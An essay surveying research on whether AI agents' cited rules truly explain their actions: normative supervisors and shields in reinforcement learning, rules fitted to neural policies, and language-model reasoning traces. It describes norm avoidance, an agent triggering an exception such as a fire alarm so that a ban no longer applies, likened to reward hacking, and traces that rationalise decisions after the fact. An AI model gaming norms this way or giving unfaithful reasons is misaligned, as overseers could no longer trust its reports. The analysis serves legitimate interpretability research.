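*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a supervisor layer that can give its reasoning for each move it blocks. The agent plays Pac-Man, where eating a "scared" ghost earns 200 points, but it is forbidden to eat ghosts. It learned its policy from the score alone, so the policy doesn't take the ban into account. Before each move, the supervisor translates the situation and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations in which rules can have exceptions and override one another. A theorem prover then determines which moves the norms allow.

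Suppose Pac-Man is at position (2, 3) and a scared ghost is at (2, 4), directly to the north. The supervisor reasons as follows:

1. The ghost is in range if Pac-Man moves north.
2. Moving north towards a scared ghost in range counts as eating it.
3. Eating ghosts is forbidden, so moving north is forbidden.

The supervisor removes "north" from the list, and the policy chooses the best of the remaining moves. Each step is a rule that someone can inspect, including the second, which connects the abstract ban to something the agent can do. The second step is deliberately cautious, so the supervisor also blocks some moves that would have been harmless because the ghost would have moved away. A careful justification would therefore be that moving north might have led to eating the ghost.

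This design also allows a simple test of whether the norm was needed to produce a move. Because the policy learned without the supervisor, it has a meaningful value for every move, including the forbidden ones. A program can therefore compare the best move on the full list with the best move on the permitted list. If they differ, the norm changed what Pac-Man did; otherwise, the policy would have chosen the same move without it.

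Sometimes every available move breaks a norm. The supervisor then scores each move by subtracting the number of norms defeated from the number applied, and chooses the move with the highest score as the lesser evil. The score ignores how important each norm is. If one move broke a single grave norm and another broke two trivial ones, the supervisor could choose the first, all else being equal. An agent that called this the lesser evil would describe the calculation correctly, but most listeners would take the phrase to mean something else.

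Neufeld and colleagues also use the supervisor to record events during the game. In a version where Pac-Man may eat only one kind of ghost, they achieved full compliance only after the record helped them identify more norms to add. In a 2022 paper, Neufeld and colleagues note that the supervisor prevents only immediate violations and that its theorem prover takes extra computing time. A shield does its planning in advance, so it can also block a step that looks harmless but would make a later violation unavoidable.

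### Training under the layer

The rule's effect is harder to separate from the policy's if the agent learns while the shield is active. Alshiekh and colleagues offer two ways to treat an action that the shield replaces during training. The agent can be punished for proposing the action, or it can receive whatever reward the replacement earned, in which case it never has to learn that its own proposal was unsafe.

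An agent punished for proposing unsafe actions will tend to stop proposing them, so overrides become rare. An unpunished agent may keep proposing theft at every visit and rely on the shield to correct it. Its log would be full of overrides, and citing the rule would be a faithful justification for each one. The punished agent's log might contain almost no overrides, even though it learned its behavior through the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to stay on in both cases, because even punishments don't guarantee a safe policy.

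A layer that acts before the policy causes a different problem. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that automatically generates shields for small grid environments, including one in which an adversary tries to catch the agent. The paper presents it as a benefit that the agent can concentrate on its task without having to learn how to avoid the adversary. But an agent that could never try a forbidden action has learned nothing about its consequences. If we switch off the shield to test whether the rule was necessary, the agent's choice may depend on values that training never corrected. In that case, the comparison that works for the Pac-Man supervisor would tell us little.

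Designers can also use the normative supervisor only during training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses it to punish forbidden actions instead of blocking them. The rule then explains why the agent acquired its policy, but not necessarily why it took a particular action. If the agent has learned to avoid theft as such, something in its policy functions as the rule. It will still cite the rule if it has learned to avoid expensive items instead, but that explanation will be mistaken. Deleting the rule after training won't distinguish these cases, because the policy stays the same until someone retrains it.

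Alcaraz identifies a further difficulty. In his design, a symbolic reasoner determines whether a norm applies in the current context, and a reinforcement learning agent learns from its judgements. The agent may learn to create circumstances where a norm no longer applies, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. He compares this to reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. His test environments include some where the agent itself can cause the exception to the norm and some where an outside event causes it.

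The shop's ban on leaving with unpaid items might have an exception for when the fire alarm is ringing. A robot that has learned to set off the alarm could then walk out with the watch and explain that the ban did not apply. This explanation would correctly report the reasoner's judgement, and the owner could confirm that in the log. But it would leave out that the robot set off the alarm in order to take the watch. The owner would have to ask about the earlier action as well to discover this.

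### What a reward can express

All these designs start from rules that people wrote. If an agent instead has to learn acceptable behaviour by watching others, its designers must decide whether it should infer norms or rewards. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) compares the two approaches. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour close to optimal. Norm inference searches for temporal logic formulas, a method Kasenberg and Scheutz had already tried on the cleaning robot.

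Their example is a robot that cares for a sick person. It must give care if the person's most recent signal was consent, and must not give care if the most recent signal withdrew it. One half of the norm is

G (consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)),

which means that after consent, the robot keeps giving care until the person withdraws it. In each step, the person has a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it, so most steps contain no signal. Kasenberg and colleagues showed a standard inverse reinforcement learning program 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each and repeated the experiment 500 times. In every trial, the resulting robot did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of steps.

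They attribute the failure to a reward that could depend only on the current situation, which did not include the person's earlier signals. They argue that adding the current state of consent to the description of the situation would require designers to know in advance which parts of the past will matter, which is almost the same as already knowing the norm. Norm inference avoids the problem because its automata, like the planner's, keep track of the past.

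The argument is sound, but the example doesn't fully support it. The situation included whether the robot had given care in the previous step. A robot could therefore follow the norm without any other memory, by starting care on consent, stopping on withdrawal and otherwise repeating its last action. A reward for choosing these actions would produce the right behaviour, but the program could not find one because it attached rewards only to situations. In this example the next situation depends only on the robot's action and on chance, so with rewards of that kind the same action is best in every situation. A robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time, which fits the results. Norm inference didn't pass the test either. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that it could find the norm in principle but would take a long time.

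The shop example is clearer. Suppose a robot's description of its situation includes what it is holding and where it is, but not what it has paid for. An honest customer and a thief leaving with the glasses would then fit the same description and take the same action, so no reward based on that description and action can penalise only the thief. A robot that learned such a reward might become reluctant to carry anything out, or willing to carry everything out, but it could not learn a ban on theft. If it cited such a ban, we could tell from its design alone that the justification was false.

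Kasenberg and colleagues also looked for norms in an agent that had none. They gave random rewards to the 16 squares of a grid, let an agent collect as much as it could, and inferred norms from its movements. In many of the 50 trials, a second agent that followed an inferred norm earned about as much as the first. They defend this use of norms with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which holds that it can be useful to predict something's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it has any. An observer can reasonably use the inferred norm this way, but if the first agent cited that norm as its reason, the justification would be false even though the norm predicts its movements well, because the rewards on the squares produced those movements.

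## Rules fitted afterwards to a neural policy

The robot that learned to avoid door alarms decides with a neural policy, and its network contains no written rule. Someone who wants it to cite rules can look for a formula that fits its behaviour and have it cite that formula. Recorded trips may be enough to find one. With access to the network, they can also simulate any situation and see how likely the robot is to take each action.

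### Searching for a formula

Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use this access to search for the temporal logic formula that best explains a policy. They supply the trained policy, a simulator, and a vocabulary of predicates, which are statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the car is less than one unit from the goal". Every candidate formula has the form

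F (task) ∧ G (constraint),

so they assume that the agent is trying to bring something about while keeping to some condition throughout.

The program writes each candidate as a string of zeros and ones. With N predicates, the string has 3N + 2 digits. There are N digits for whether each predicate has a "not" in front of it, N for whether it belongs to the task or the constraint, and N for which of two groups it joins there. The last two digits determine how "and" and "or" connect the groups. Suppose the vocabulary for the shop contains only "item" (the robot leaves with an item) and "theft" (it leaves with an unpaid item). The string for F item ∧ G ¬theft is then

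01 01 00 00.

Two formulas are neighbours if their strings differ in one digit. For example, changing the second digit to 0 gives F item ∧ G theft, which requires the robot to steal at every step. The search starts from a random formula, scores its neighbours, moves to the best one if it scores better than the current formula, and repeats this up to ten times. If no neighbour is better, the search tries slightly more distant formulas before it stops. It then starts again from another random formula.

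A simple way to score a formula would be to count how many of the policy's trajectories satisfy it. Yuasa and colleagues reject this because it would favour formulas that are true of almost anything, such as one that joins all the predicates with "or". Instead, their program trains a new policy to satisfy the candidate formula and compares it with the original policy in randomly sampled states. The difference in a state s is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

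D(s) = Σ p(a) log (p(a) / q(a)), summed over the actions a,

where p(a) is the probability that the new policy takes action a, and q(a) is the same probability for the original. It is zero if the two policies choose with the same probabilities. If the new policy leaves the watch 90% of the time and the original leaves it 50% of the time, D(s) is about 0.37.

The formula's score is a weighted average of D(s), and lower is better. States count for more when the original policy strongly favors one action, since a state where it favors none is poor evidence of its objective. The program discards any formula that the new policy can't learn to satisfy, including the one about constant theft.

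### What the search found

In most of their tests, Yuasa and colleagues trained a policy to satisfy a known formula and checked whether the search could recover it. In the first test, a capture-the-flag game, four predicates allowed 640 formulas. Two of ten searches found the right one, each after examining about a tenth of the possibilities. Examining a formula took three training runs, so each of these searches needed nearly 200. In a car-parking task with 96 possible formulas, three of eight searches succeeded. In a robot navigation task, six of eight succeeded according to the results table, but all eight according to the text. Unsuccessful searches ended at formulas with worse scores, so the right formula always had the best score.

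These tests favour the method, because the correct answer was among the candidates and the original policy came from the same training procedure as the policies used for scoring. A further test is closer to real use. It involved a navigation robot trained with an ordinary reward, which depended on its distance from the goal and on whether it reached the goal or a hazard. There was also a vase, which the robot could touch without penalty. The eight searches ended at three different formulas, in which ∨ means "or":

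| Formula | Meaning | Divergence (× 10⁻⁴) | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (goal ∨ ¬vase) ∧ G ¬hazard | At some point the robot is at the goal or clear of the vase, and it never enters a hazard | 3.0501 | 1 |
| F ¬goal ∧ G (¬hazard ∨ ¬vase) | At some point it is away from the goal, and it is never in a hazard and at the vase at once | 3.0504 | 5 |
| F (goal ∨ hazard) ∧ G ¬vase | At some point it reaches the goal or a hazard, and it never touches the vase | 3.0508 | 2 |

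The scores differ by less than 0.03%, but the formulas describe very different behavior. The one with the best score correctly includes avoiding hazards, but its task is nearly trivial because the robot completes it as soon as it is clear of the vase. Yuasa and colleagues consider this reasonable, since the robot reached the goal only about 60% of the time and their method has to put every predicate somewhere in the formula. The formula that most searches returned is satisfied by almost any trip. The remaining one treats a hazard as an acceptable destination and forbids touching the vase, which the robot had no reason to avoid and sometimes hit.

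A robot that cited the ban on touching the vase would be giving a false reason, even though the ban fits its behaviour almost as well as the best formula does. Anyone choosing among rules that fit about equally well could also pick the most flattering one.

The fitted rule also depends on which predicates the search can use. If the vocabulary for the shop has no predicate for the alarm, the search can't discover that a robot is avoiding it. If we add one, every formula has to include it, even when the robot ignores alarms. And as long as every theft sets off an alarm and nothing else does, "never steal" and "never set off the alarm" are true of the same trips.

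### Formulas that separate two sets of trips

A later method avoids the hundreds of training runs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026) train TLNet, a network whose weights represent the parts of a formula, to distinguish 500 trajectories from the policy from 500 by an agent that moves at random. They then remove the smallest weights step by step until a short formula remains. The remaining weights indicate how much each predicate matters. The process takes two to three minutes.

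Across seven scenarios, the formulas classified 87% to 99% of new trajectories correctly on average. Yuasa and colleagues repeated the training ten times in each scenario. All ten runs produced the same formula in only one scenario, and in the other six the most common formula appeared in at least 60% of the runs.

A formula could be highly accurate and still leave out an important rule. In one scenario, a robot arm had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle. TLNet reached 99% accuracy and produced the same formula in all ten runs, but the formula didn't mention the obstacle. Yuasa and colleagues think this is probably because the arm touched the obstacle too rarely in the data. An older method, run for comparison, reached 97% with the formula that the block is always at the target, which is impossible because the arm first has to push it there.

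In another pair of scenarios, one capture-the-flag agent earned points for eliminating its opponent and the other did not. TLNet still produced nearly the same formula and weights for both. Yuasa and colleagues count this in its favour, reasoning that the best strategy is the same with either reward. They are right if the formula is only meant to summarise behaviour, but we can't use it to work out which reward produced that behaviour.

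TLNet's formulas describe how a policy differs from random movement. Kim and colleagues' *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (2019) looks for formulas that describe how one set of plans differs from another. A Bayesian method like this gives each formula a prior probability, then raises or lowers that probability according to how well the formula accounts for the plans. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) similarly compares desirable and undesirable strategies that agents have learned, using formulas that can include probabilities.

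Kasenberg and colleagues point out that Kim's group wants to describe briefly how two plans differ, whereas they themselves want to justify the agent's choice of plan. Suppose we compare an honest shopping robot's trips with those of a thief that never pays. "It never leaves with anything unpaid" and "it always goes to the till" are both true only of the honest trips. But the honest robot's rules don't require it to go to the till. It goes there only so that it can take something home without stealing it.

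The scoring method can also favour a rule that the agent doesn't have. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) describes a related Bayesian method for inferring formulas from demonstrations, and explains that if the data fit both a strict formula and a looser one, the strict formula makes the data more likely. This is sensible, because otherwise no formula could score higher than one that allowed everything. But suppose the honest robot always breaks the tie between the two items by buying the glasses. "Never steal and never pick up the watch" then fits its trips and is stricter than "never steal". Unless the prior penalises longer formulas strongly enough, the method will infer that the robot has a rule against picking up the watch.

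### Why a 98% match proves little

Fidelity is the share of sampled cases in which a stated rule or simple model predicts the action the agent takes. Suppose we sample 1,000 states from simulated shopping trips and compare a neural policy with a simple model, "bring items home, but never steal". In 980 of these states, the ban on theft doesn't change what the robot should do, which is to walk to the shelf, pick up the glasses or pay for them. The ban conflicts with the goal in only 20 states, for example when the robot has spent its money and is standing next to the watch.

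A policy that ignores the ban in all 20 of these states and agrees with the model everywhere else has a fidelity of 98%. In general, if c is the share of conflict states and p is the share of those in which the policy obeys the rule, then

fidelity = 1 − c (1 − p),

provided that the policy matches the model in all other states. With c = 0.02, the difference between always stealing and never stealing is only two percentage points. Ordinary clumsiness can easily outweigh this:

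| Policy | Matches in 980 ordinary states | Matches in 20 conflict states | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals whenever it can | 980 | 0 | 98% |
| Never steals, but often takes a detour | 950 | 20 | 97% |

Scoring the conflict states separately fixes this. On those states, the thief gets 0 out of 20 and the clumsy robot gets 20 out of 20. We can find them by working out the best action with and without the rule and keeping the states where the two actions differ. For a neural policy, one could adapt the 2023 method by training one policy for the goal alone and another for the goal with the ban, then comparing the original policy with both wherever the two new policies disagree.

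Choosing states at random is risky. If 2% of states involve a conflict, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none. Even with 20 conflict states, a policy that steals in one out of seven has about a 5% chance of passing them all. It would be better to generate a few hundred conflict states by placing the robot in front of goods it can't afford.

The weights in the 2023 method don't solve this problem and can make it worse. They depend on how certain the original policy is, not on whether the rule makes a difference. If a robot can only take the watch or leave it, and is equally likely to do either, that state has a weight of zero. A policy trained on the ban might almost always leave the watch, but its disagreement with the original policy would not affect the score. Yuasa and colleagues do find that the weights help, since the search no longer found the right formula without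 them.

A rule may score perfectly on conflict states and still be the wrong explanation. The robot that avoids alarms will leave the watch in all 20 states if every shop has a working alarm. To tell the two explanations apart, we need states in which avoiding theft and avoiding alarms lead to different actions, such as a shop with a broken alarm. We can only construct such states for explanations we have thought of.

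### Clauses that do no work

A policy can also satisfy a rule without ever being in a situation where the rule matters. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, illustrates this with FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice. The formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset),

where the last part means that an agent that steps on an activation square must later visit a reset square. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without falling into a hole. One visits the activation square and then the reset square, while the other avoids the activation square altogether. Both satisfy the whole formula, but only on the path through the activation square does the agent have to reset anything.

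To test whether the reset mattered, Bacchiani replaces "reset" with something impossible. The last part of the formula then becomes G ¬act, "never step on the activation square". If a path still satisfies the changed formula, the requirement to reset did no work on it. For a policy, Bacchiani defines a vacuity score,

V = 1 − P(the clause was needed, given that the trajectory satisfied the formula).

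A policy that always avoids the activation square has V = 1, and one that always resets has V = 0. Bacchiani also calculates the lowest score any successful policy could have, because the environment sometimes gives an agent no chance to make a clause matter.

The same could happen with G (pickup(watch) → F putdown(watch)), which requires the robot to put the watch back if it picks it up. A robot that never touches watches satisfies this rule. It could say that it always puts watches back, and the rule would be consistent with all of its trips without explaining any of them.

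Bacchiani also proves a result that limits what we can learn by retraining. Suppose that a strong formula implies a weaker one, and that some policy is certain to satisfy the strong formula. If training rewards only whether a trajectory satisfies the formula, this policy is optimal for both formulas. Designers who weaken a rule and retrain may therefore get the same policy back, even if the rule shaped the original training. If they get a different policy, the reason may only be that training settled on another optimal one.

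The proof doesn't directly cover the 2023 search, whose rewards also depend on how clearly a trajectory satisfies each condition. But one formula can have several optimal policies in that search too. Yuasa and colleagues trained three policies for each formula in capture-the-flag and parking to reduce the effect of chance, but only one in the navigation task. A second round of training might therefore have put the three nearly tied formulas in a different order.

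### What fitted rules are good for

Fitted rules are still useful. A shop owner can't interpret a network with thousands of parameters, but can remember a rule as short as "it brings things home and never leaves without paying." The formula is also precise enough for a program to check on every trip and alert the owner at the first violation.

Fitted formulas can also expose faults in a policy. In the parking task, two of the unsuccessful searches returned a formula in which the car eventually meets the other vehicle and never reaches the goal and the wall at the same time. Yuasa and colleagues connect this with real failures in which the car hit the other vehicle before it could park. The formula was wrong about what the policy had learned to do, but it pointed to a fault an engineer would want to fix.

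The best argument for fitted rules is that they make predictions. A formula that includes a ban on theft implies that the robot won't take the watch from a shop with a broken alarm. If the robot takes it, the formula was wrong. If the formula's predictions keep holding in conflict states and in states chosen to separate it from its rivals, it is reasonable to think that something in the network functions as the rule. That would satisfy the third condition for citing a rule, since a rule can guide a decision without being written down. A fitted rule can therefore be faithful, but the evidence has to come from these predictions and not from the original score.

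Until then, the robot should say "I behaved as a robot with a rule against theft would have behaved" rather than "I left the watch because stealing is forbidden". The second sentence adds a claim about what caused the decision, which the fit alone doesn't support.

### Rudin's objection

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions we should use interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. She reasoned that an explanation that agreed with the opaque model in every case could replace it. If the explanation agrees in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust it. The thief is an example, since the rule fitted to it has 98% fidelity and all of the rule's errors are thefts.

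Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that their model assumed a linear effect of age, whereas COMPAS appears to treat age non-linearly, so the apparent effect of race might come from the fitted model and not from COMPAS. She still doesn't recommend COMPAS, and points out that three short rules about age, sex and past offences predict new arrests about as accurately.

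Others dispute how widely this argument applies. Rudin's case is strongest for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. The navigation robot in the 2023 tests received 72 numbers at every step, and it is much less clear which short list of rules could steer it. Rudin replies that people often assume, without checking, that opaque models are more accurate.

What counts as interpretable is also not always clear. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2016 that a very deep decision tree or a long list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that someone has to verify a claim of interpretability applies here too. They would also accept a sufficiently faithful explanation, where Rudin would want a different model. Her standard seems right to me for a new system used in bail decisions, but it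 doesn't help anyone who has to examine an opaque system already in use.

Some researchers try to keep the advantages of both approaches by learning a formula and then letting it control the agent. In *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) infer a temporal logic formula from expert demonstrations and use it to compute the robot's behaviour. The formula may misdescribe what the experts were doing, but a robot that cites it is citing part of its own decision procedure. Its mistake would be like that of the newcomer who sincerely follows a norm the community doesn't have. Ferfoglia's doctoral thesis applies the same principle to classifying measurements over time, using one mechanism to produce both the prediction and its explanation.

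The research group behind the two fitting methods is also working on agents that are explainable by design, which combine temporal logic with learning at several levels, according to the University of Illinois' *Explainable and Verifiable Learning* page. In a shopping robot of this kind, a formula might require the robot to pay before it leaves, while a neural network controls how it walks to the till. The robot could then faithfully cite the formula as its reason for paying, but not for turning left at the shelves.

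## Language models that name the rule they follow

A language model can generate the sentence about stealing by itself, whereas a neural policy can't cite a rule until somebody fits one to it. Suppose a language model controls the shopping robot, and the owner has given it both rules in plain English. Before acting, the model generates a passage that works out what the robot can afford, mentions the ban on theft and ends with the conclusion that the robot should leave the watch. Researchers call this passage a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. The model then generates the action, with the trace as part of its input.

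The trace comes before the action, so it could have helped produce the action, unlike a rule fitted afterwards. But the outcome may have been settled before the trace began, or the action may depart from the trace's conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) therefore requires the reasoning steps to be causally relevant and the conclusion to depend causally on them. It counts an explanation as faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine. This is stricter than the four conditions for citing a rule, under which an agent may name one of several reasons. The paper also warns that a model may generate plausible legal reasoning that hides a bias from its training data.

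### Training a model to recall the rules

Developers can include a full rule book with every request, but this makes the input long and slow to process, and the model may still miss the rule that matters. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before it answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe the procedure:

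1. Developers collect harmful and harmless requests and label each with a safety category, such as privacy or violence. Each category has a written policy.
2. A reasoning model receives a request together with the policy and generates a trace and an answer.
3. The developers remove the policy, keeping only the request, the trace and the answer. Another model scores these examples, and the developers discard the poor ones.
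4. They train a model on the remaining examples, so it learns to reason about a policy that is no longer in its input.
5. Often they then use reinforcement learning, with a model scoring the answers.

OpenAI trained its open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B this way. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) includes one of the model's traces for a request about equipping a drug laboratory. In the trace, the model classifies the request as disallowed content and names a policy on "Illicit behavior". It then refuses.

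This training makes it more likely, but doesn't guarantee, that something in the network functions as the rule, as the third condition for citing a rule requires. The training rewards traces that read like good reasoning from a policy, followed by good answers, but nothing in the procedure checks that the answer depends on the policy in the trace. Jacovi and Goldberg had a similar worry about text generators trained on human explanations. Unlike those generators, a reasoning model generates its answer after the trace and can use the trace to produce it.

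Pathmanathan and Huang trained small models on traces from other reasoning models, most of them larger. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, and these also tended to contain reasoning. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had drawn an unsafe answer got safe answers in more than half of the samples. A trace that discusses a policy is therefore weak evidence that the answer will follow that policy.

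They attribute the unsafe answers to tendencies the model had before this training. For each answer, they compared the trained model's word probabilities with the original model's, and on average these were closer for unsafe answers than for safe ones. This fits the idea that those tendencies sometimes override the new reasoning. But it is a correlation, and it shows only that the original model would also have been comparatively likely to give the unsafe answers.

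### Swapping the rule

A direct way to test a cited rule is to change the rule, keep the facts fixed and see whether the decision changes. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, did this with legal decisions. They tested seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, instructing each to reason step by step, name the legal authority it relied on and finish with a verdict. Their four tasks use "authority" loosely:

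| Task | What the model decides | What changes | How often the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Whether a state violated a given article of the European Convention on Human Rights | The article | 31.0–58.6% |
| SCOTUS | Whether a US Supreme Court opinion belongs to a given area of law | The area | 30.0–76.7% |
| ContractNLI | Whether a confidentiality agreement contains a given obligation | The obligation | 43.3–50.0% |
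| CaseHOLD | Which of five legal holdings fills a gap in a court decision | The name of a cited case | 0.0–21.7% |

Each range runs from the least to the most responsive model. The ECHR and SCOTUS ranges come from the main pair of authorities, and a second pair gave similar results.

Sadhu and colleagues explain the method with an example in which prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. The model has to say whether this violated Article 8, which protects private life. It then judges the same facts under Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should find a violation only of Article 8.

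The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, but their verdicts changed much less reliably. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, had the highest rate of changed verdicts on SCOTUS (76.7%) but an average one on ECHR (40.0%). A model built for legal reasoning did no better overall than the general ones. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it.

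Some verdicts would have changed even without a new article. On the ECHR task, Sadhu and colleagues also reworded the question for five of the models while keeping the article and the facts the same, and this changed 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts. For each model, this was less than half the rate for a new article, so most of the effect seems to come from the article itself.

Each comparison used only 30 cases per model. Qwen3-14B changed its verdict in 31.0% of the ECHR cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.8% to 48.3%. Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict in 58.6%, with an interval of 41.4% to 75.9%. The two intervals overlap, and Sadhu and colleagues say that most differences between models are too small to distinguish from chance.

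### When a verdict ought to change

A model can be right to give the same verdict under two different rules, because both rules can warrant it. Guards who beat a prisoner and then read his letters may have violated both articles, so a model could correctly find a violation each time. Similarly, "yes" may be the correct answer both when we ask whether the shopping robot complied with the ban on theft and when we ask whether it complied with the one-item limit.

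In the contract task, the correct answers for the two obligations differed in only 12 of the 30 cases, so a model that made no mistakes would have changed its verdict in 40% of cases. The six models tested on this task changed theirs in 43.3% to 50.0% of cases. The rate of changed verdicts would therefore make an error-free model seem less sensitive to the obligation than any of the six.

Sadhu and colleagues recognise the problem and also report results for cases where the correct verdicts differ. In those cases, the rate on the contract task rises to between 50.0% and 66.7%, and on ECHR and SCOTUS it rises for three of the five models they retested. These results are much better evidence, because a model that applied both authorities correctly would change its verdict every time.

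Even so, the models may have considered each authority and made ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model judges each question separately and is right with probability a. When the correct verdicts differ, its own two verdicts differ if it is right about both or wrong about both, which has the probability

a² + (1 − a)².

On the contract task, the models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 76.7%. Putting these values into the formula gives rates from 51% to 64%, very close to the observed rates. The calculation is rough, since mistakes about the same contract may not be independent and accuracy on those 12 cases may differ from the average. Because reading the obligations carelessly and ignoring them would both cause mistakes, the contract results don't show which the models did.

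The case-name task has a different weakness. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text and all five possible holdings unchanged. A model that understood the excerpt would have no reason to choose a different holding, just as the robot should still leave the watch if somebody changes "Rule 4: never steal" to "Rule 9: never steal" in its owner's list. The low rates on this task are therefore no evidence against the models. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name may have been redundant, and they base their conclusion on the other three tasks.

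A changed verdict doesn't prove much either. Replacing Article 8 with Article 3 also changes the question, so a model could answer differently by recalling which articles courts usually find violated in prison cases, without applying the text of either article. Sadhu and colleagues say their design cannot fully rule this out.

They also tried to find out when each model reached its verdict. At the end of every sentence in the trace, they translated the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the network has computed at that point, into a provisional verdict. No model settled on a verdict before naming the authority, but the method could hardly have found anything else, because the models named the authority in their opening sentence, as instructed, and the first reading came at the end of that sentence. After settling, the models named the authority again in 20% to 70% of the ECHR cases.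 This doesn't reveal much, because a model can use a rule without repeating its name.

These objections don't affect the finding that the name of the authority appears in nearly every answer, whether or not the verdict depends on the authority. A reader who sees the name therefore learns almost nothing about the verdict. This applies to models that have to name an authority. The experiment didn't test names that a model volunteers, which might be more informative.

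### Refusals that form early

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied where the decision to refuse a harmful request forms in four open-weight reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B. They recorded the model's hidden state at the first token (a word or part of a word) of each reasoning trace and trained a simple classifier on it to predict whether the model would end up refusing.

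The classifier had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where chance is 0.5. A similar classifier that received only the text of the first token did little better than chance, so the information was in the hidden state, not the word. This information was already present at the end of the prompt, before the model had generated any reasoning.

To see what the rest of the trace contributed, Ri and colleagues generated eight traces for each request, cut them off at various points and sampled eight final answers from each shortened trace. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, then

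4q (1 − q)

measures how far the answers disagree. It is 0 if they all agree and 1 if half of them refuse. After the first fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2, which is the value for a trace where about one answer in twenty goes the other way.

Switching the reasoning off also had a limited effect. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each request with reasoning and 32 without. For 70% to 97% of requests, the majority decision was the same in both conditions. The percentage depended on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. No model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three of the four mainly became more willing to comply, while GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse.

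Many traces seem to change direction, with one sentence leaning towards refusal and a later one towards compliance. About 74% of these changes came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. A trace can therefore contain a long passage weighing a policy against a request when the weighing no longer affects the answer.

Ri and colleagues describe the reasoning as largely a rationalisation after the fact. That may be right about the text, but the rule it cites could still have played a part. Deliberative alignment changes the network, so the policy could influence the hidden state before the trace mentions it, much as concern for his passengers' safety probably guided Captain Sullenberger. If a policy learned in training produced the early refusal, a trace that cites the policy afterwards correctly identifies the cause, even though the trace was written too late to affect the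 refusal. To find out, we would have to train the model on a different policy and see whether the refusal disappeared.

### How the reasoning can still matter

Yamaguchi and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They gave four open-weight models, two of which Ri and colleagues also used, 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. They generated five traces for each request and five answers from each trace, then scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the outcome were fixed before the trace began, answers from different traces would vary no more than answers from the same trace.

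In all four models, the answers varied much less once the trace was fixed. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation among answers from the same trace was only 0.003. Some requests were refused regardless of what the trace contained, but for others the outcome depended on which trace the model happened to generate.

This comparison alone doesn't show which part of the trace mattered. If a trace ends by concluding that the model must refuse, the model will nearly always refuse, even if the outcome was settled long before that sentence. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore cut the traces into sentences and had the model continue from different points. They did this for 32 requests per model, chosen because different traces had led to opposite outcomes.

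For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason from a larger model's traces, the first sentence of the trace was often enough to settle whether the model complied or refused. In response to a request for how to commit identity theft, all 15 continuations refused when the trace opened by noting that someone was asking how to do this. When it opened with the model trying to figure out how someone might do it, the average compliance score was 0.98. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a second model that had learned from the same larger model. GPT-OSS-20B settled on complying or refusing more gradually over the course of the trace.

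Neither of those opening sentences mentions a rule. If a trace with the first opening later cited a policy against helping criminals, the policy would appear only after the sentence that had determined the decision. The policy might still be why the model reacts to that opening as it does, but we couldn't tell from the trace alone.

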